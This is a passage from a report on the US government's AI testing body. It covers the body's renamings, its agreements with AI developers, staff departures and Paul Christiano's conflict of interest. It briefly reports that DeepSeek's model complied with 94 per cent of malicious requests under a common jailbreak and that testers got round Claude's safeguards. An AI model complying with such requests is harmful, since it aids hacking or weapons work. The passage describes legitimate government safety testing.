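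On the first day of the meeting, Raimondo's department announced a domestic counterpart, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. The institute chaired the task force, which brought together experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. It made permanent the kind of help Kelly had wanted from other agencies. The o1 evaluation, published a month later, drew on experts from several of the same organisations.

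### The agreements and the network in 2026

The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continued under the Trump administration in revised form. On 5 May 2026 the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced that it had renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

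Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of their own at the same time, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure abilities the models would otherwise refuse to use. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government give feedback through the TRAINS task force.

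This is good evidence for the view that early cooperation would build the government's ability to test. But early cooperation did not bring in every company. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing The New York Times, reported that by June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to reviews. The administration was pressing the company by email. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had invited developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before sharing them with trusted partners, but Meta was free to decline.

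In September, Meta signed a White House accord on AI safety, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord consists of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is separate from the testing agreements, so Meta's signature does not show that it has accepted the center's tests.

Participation was still voluntary at the end of September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House finalised a framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center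 for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government now tests far more models than it did in 2024, but the public has less chance to learn the results.

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes what the members had been doing together from the start. The American purpose has changed more. Latonero's task was to develop common guidance and tests with other governments. The center's current mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Joint testing can serve both aims, because a company may prefer one test that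 ten governments accept to ten separate tests. But other governments may be slower to trust a partner that openly seeks to dominate the standards they write together.

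## How did the founding team break up, and where did its members go?

The team began to lose its leaders within weeks of President Trump's return to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending companies' duty to report on their most powerful models. The institute survived, but NIST had no permanent director. According to Meyer, Laurie Locascio had stepped down at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards.

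Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January that Tabassi would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, which studies how to govern new technologies. She started on 10 March. At NIST, she had worked through several changes of government, under presidents of both parties.

Kelly left on 5 February, almost exactly a year after Raimondo appointed her. Her departure was no great surprise, since she had come from Biden's White House. Insurance Journal reported that the Trump administration had not said what it wanted to do with the institute. In a farewell post on LinkedIn, Kelly called the institute's future "bright" and wrote that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill.

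The institute was then absent from the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Reuters had reported beforehand that the American delegation would not include its staff. Less than three months earlier, the institute had hosted the International Network's first meeting. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain, the Americans' closest partner, didn't sign either. Days later it renamed its own body the AI Security Institute, removing "safety" from the name before the United States did, and dropped its work on bias and disinformation.

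### The plan to dismiss NIST staff

On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The targets were people still on probation, which usually covers the first year of a job at American agencies. The cuts would have hit the institute unusually hard because most of its staff were new. Meyer thought they might put an end to it. Jason Green-Lowe, the head of the Center for AI Policy, told him that the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security.

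Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, put the number at 497. He wrote that supporters of the cuts could argue that removing cautious officials would speed up progress in AI. He answered that NIST carries out the technical side of AI policies chosen by others and does not set national priorities, so firing its experts would mostly make those policies harder to implement.

Both articles were about a plan. The 497 people were spread across the agency and included some working on the CHIPS Act's support for chip manufacturing, so Frazier was imprecise when he later wrote of "500 AI experts". We also can't tell from this figure how many people NIST eventually dismissed, or how many of them worked at the institute. Meyer's suggestion that the institute was "effectively done for" turned out to be wrong, since its successor continued the testing.

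### A new name and a new mission

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the one in cybersecurity, where NIST writes standards and the rest of the world follows them. On 3 June 2025 he renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick complained in his statement that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. His list of tasks for the center is more informative.

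| Area | The institute in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and get people to use it | Help companies develop and secure commercial AI, and act as their main contact in government for testing |
| Model tests | Voluntary agreements, with threats to national security first | Voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
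| Rivals' models | No separate task | Compare them with American models and look for hidden weaknesses or foreign influence |
| Other governments | Develop common guidance and tests | Oppose foreign rules that burden American companies, and make American standards dominant |
| Civil society | A senior adviser, Reich, to lead contact | No separate task |

People who thought the administration had abandoned safety had good evidence. It had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and stated purpose. Frazier had written in February that the administration had "no intention of continuing Biden's AI safety agenda", and Lutnick's statement confirmed this. Lutnick's emphasis on "demonstrable" risks also favoured dangers that testers could already show in a laboratory over loss of control, which Christiano feared most but which was still largely a prediction in 2025.

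The opposite reading is that the core work continued under a more acceptable name. The center kept the voluntary agreements and the tests of whether AI models can help with hacking and weapons, and Christiano stayed to work on them. Kelly had also put national security first, so Lutnick changed less in this respect than he implied.

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gives some support to both readings. In September 2025 the center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The institute had done much the same kind of safety testing in 2024, when it got round the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude, but the center now used the testing to show that American products were better than Chinese ones.

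On balance, the institute kept its testing but lost its wider purpose. This loss matters most for work that the companies had no interest in funding, such as involving civil society or studying risks that nobody could yet demonstrate.

### Three heads in one year

In April 2026 the department hired a director for the center and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) identified him as Collin Burns. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July.

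The department gave no reason for Fall's resignation, but one of its officials told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). That may be true, but Axios called the departure abrupt, and the department had no permanent successor ready. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as NIST's director only on 30 June, so he had to run the center while also running an agency with thousands of employees.

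The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had still not done so on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that Raman was doing both jobs. By then the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, and NIST now uses it as the title of a web page on the subject that it created in 2017 and last changed on 30 September 2026. Researchers usually use the word more narrowly, for AI that is much better than people at almost everything. The new name therefore doesn't indicate that the center has turned to the systems that worry Christiano.

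A change in who supervises the staff may matter more than the change of name. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs. It gets $10 million a year, the most Congress allowed the institute in 2024 and about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

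The critics have the better case as long as the center doesn't publish its results. If it did, outsiders could compare the testers' findings with what the White House said about them. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### Where the seven went

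Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on its Beneficial Deployments team, which promotes the use of the company's models in education, health and nonprofit work. Tabassi was still at Brookings in June 2026, when she appeared on its podcast. Reich had been on loan from Stanford and returned to his professorship there. In his March 2025 talk, he described the institute's work and its shortage of money more candidly than serving officials usually can.

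Much less information is available about Russell, Latonero and Campbell. It is uncertain when each left the institute and whether any returned to an earlier employer.

### Christiano's two posts

Christiano stayed after the change of government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* gives his title as head of AI safety, but some later accounts wrongly say he held Kelly's job as head of the whole institute. Patel made this mistake when introducing Christiano on his podcast, and Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) repeated it.

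He later became a technical adviser at the center. An undated profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him in this role and as executive director of the Alignment Research Center, so he seems to have returned to running his old nonprofit while still advising the government.

On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and owns a large stake in it. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs and which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a director of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation announced that he would attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

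Sources conflict on whether he kept the government post. The Foundation wrote that he "is a Senior Tech Advisor" at the center and added in a footnote that, as an adviser, he would "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", a promise that would make little sense if he were leaving. Axios, however, wrote that he "served as" an adviser. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department, which is probably a muddled description of CAISI itself.

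The Foundation's account is the most reliable because the Foundation had to settle the terms with him, so he almost certainly held both posts when he joined the board. It is unclear whether he still held the government post in December. Patel's written introduction from November puts his job as head of AI safety in the past and does not mention the advisory post. He was still on OpenAI's board at that point.

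### The conflict of interest

Two of the seven had now taken positions at the two companies that signed the August 2024 agreements. One worry about such moves is that officials may go easy on a company that might employ them later. Another is that they take their contacts and inside knowledge with them.

Nothing in the institute's published work suggests that Kelly favoured Anthropic. The institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day and in the same terms, and later reported publicly that testers had got round the safeguards on Anthropic's model. Her new team works on uses of AI rather than on government policy. But the full agreements are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the two companies were treated equally.

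The response to Christiano's appointment was partly about the industry as a whole. Financial News reported that unnamed critics said AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation. It listed other examples from 2026. Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's AI plan at the White House, joined OpenAI in July, and Anthropic made Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, a director in February. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister whose government set up the British institute, also advises Anthropic. These examples show that the companies want people who know how governments work, but not that these people have changed any rules.

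Unlike the rest, Christiano appears to have served the government and OpenAI at the same time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, said that Christiano's experience with AI safety and standards in government would strengthen the board's oversight. That experience is useful to a safety committee, but it also makes critics of such hires uneasy.

Recusal deals with part of the problem. The promise covers evaluations of every company's models, not only OpenAI's, which is sensible because a bad result for Anthropic could be good for OpenAI. But the center also writes general guidance on testing and security. OpenAI has an interest in that too, and it is unclear from the footnote whether such guidance counts as an OpenAI-related matter.

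Christiano gave his reasons on the day he joined. He believed that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce that risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". He argued that developers could do a lot without waiting for governments, by slowing down where necessary, sharing their evidence about risks and working towards common safety standards. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify. He did not discuss his government post.

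His conduct since then counts in his favour. In November he publicly called for a pause in work on training algorithms, which a company would be unlikely to hire a lobbyist to say. According to Constantin, he thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he did not say what anyone's position was. He has clearly kept his independence in public, though his influence in the boardroom is harder to judge.

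The last defence is that very few people can do this work. Frazier noted that only 205 people received AI doctorates in 2022, and that much higher pay draws many experts away from government to private laboratories. If governments refused to hire anyone with industry ties, and companies refused to hire former officials, both would have to rely on people who knew less about frontier models. Christiano had such ties when he entered government, having spent years at OpenAI and served on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that oversees Anthropic. Financial News reported that he left the trust when he joined the institute in 2024.

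The shortage of experts is a good reason to let them move between government and industry, but a weaker reason to let them do both jobs at once. Christiano's rarest skill is evaluating frontier models, and his recusal stops him from using it for the government. If he resigned as an adviser, the center would lose little more than it already has, and the conflict of interest would largely disappear.
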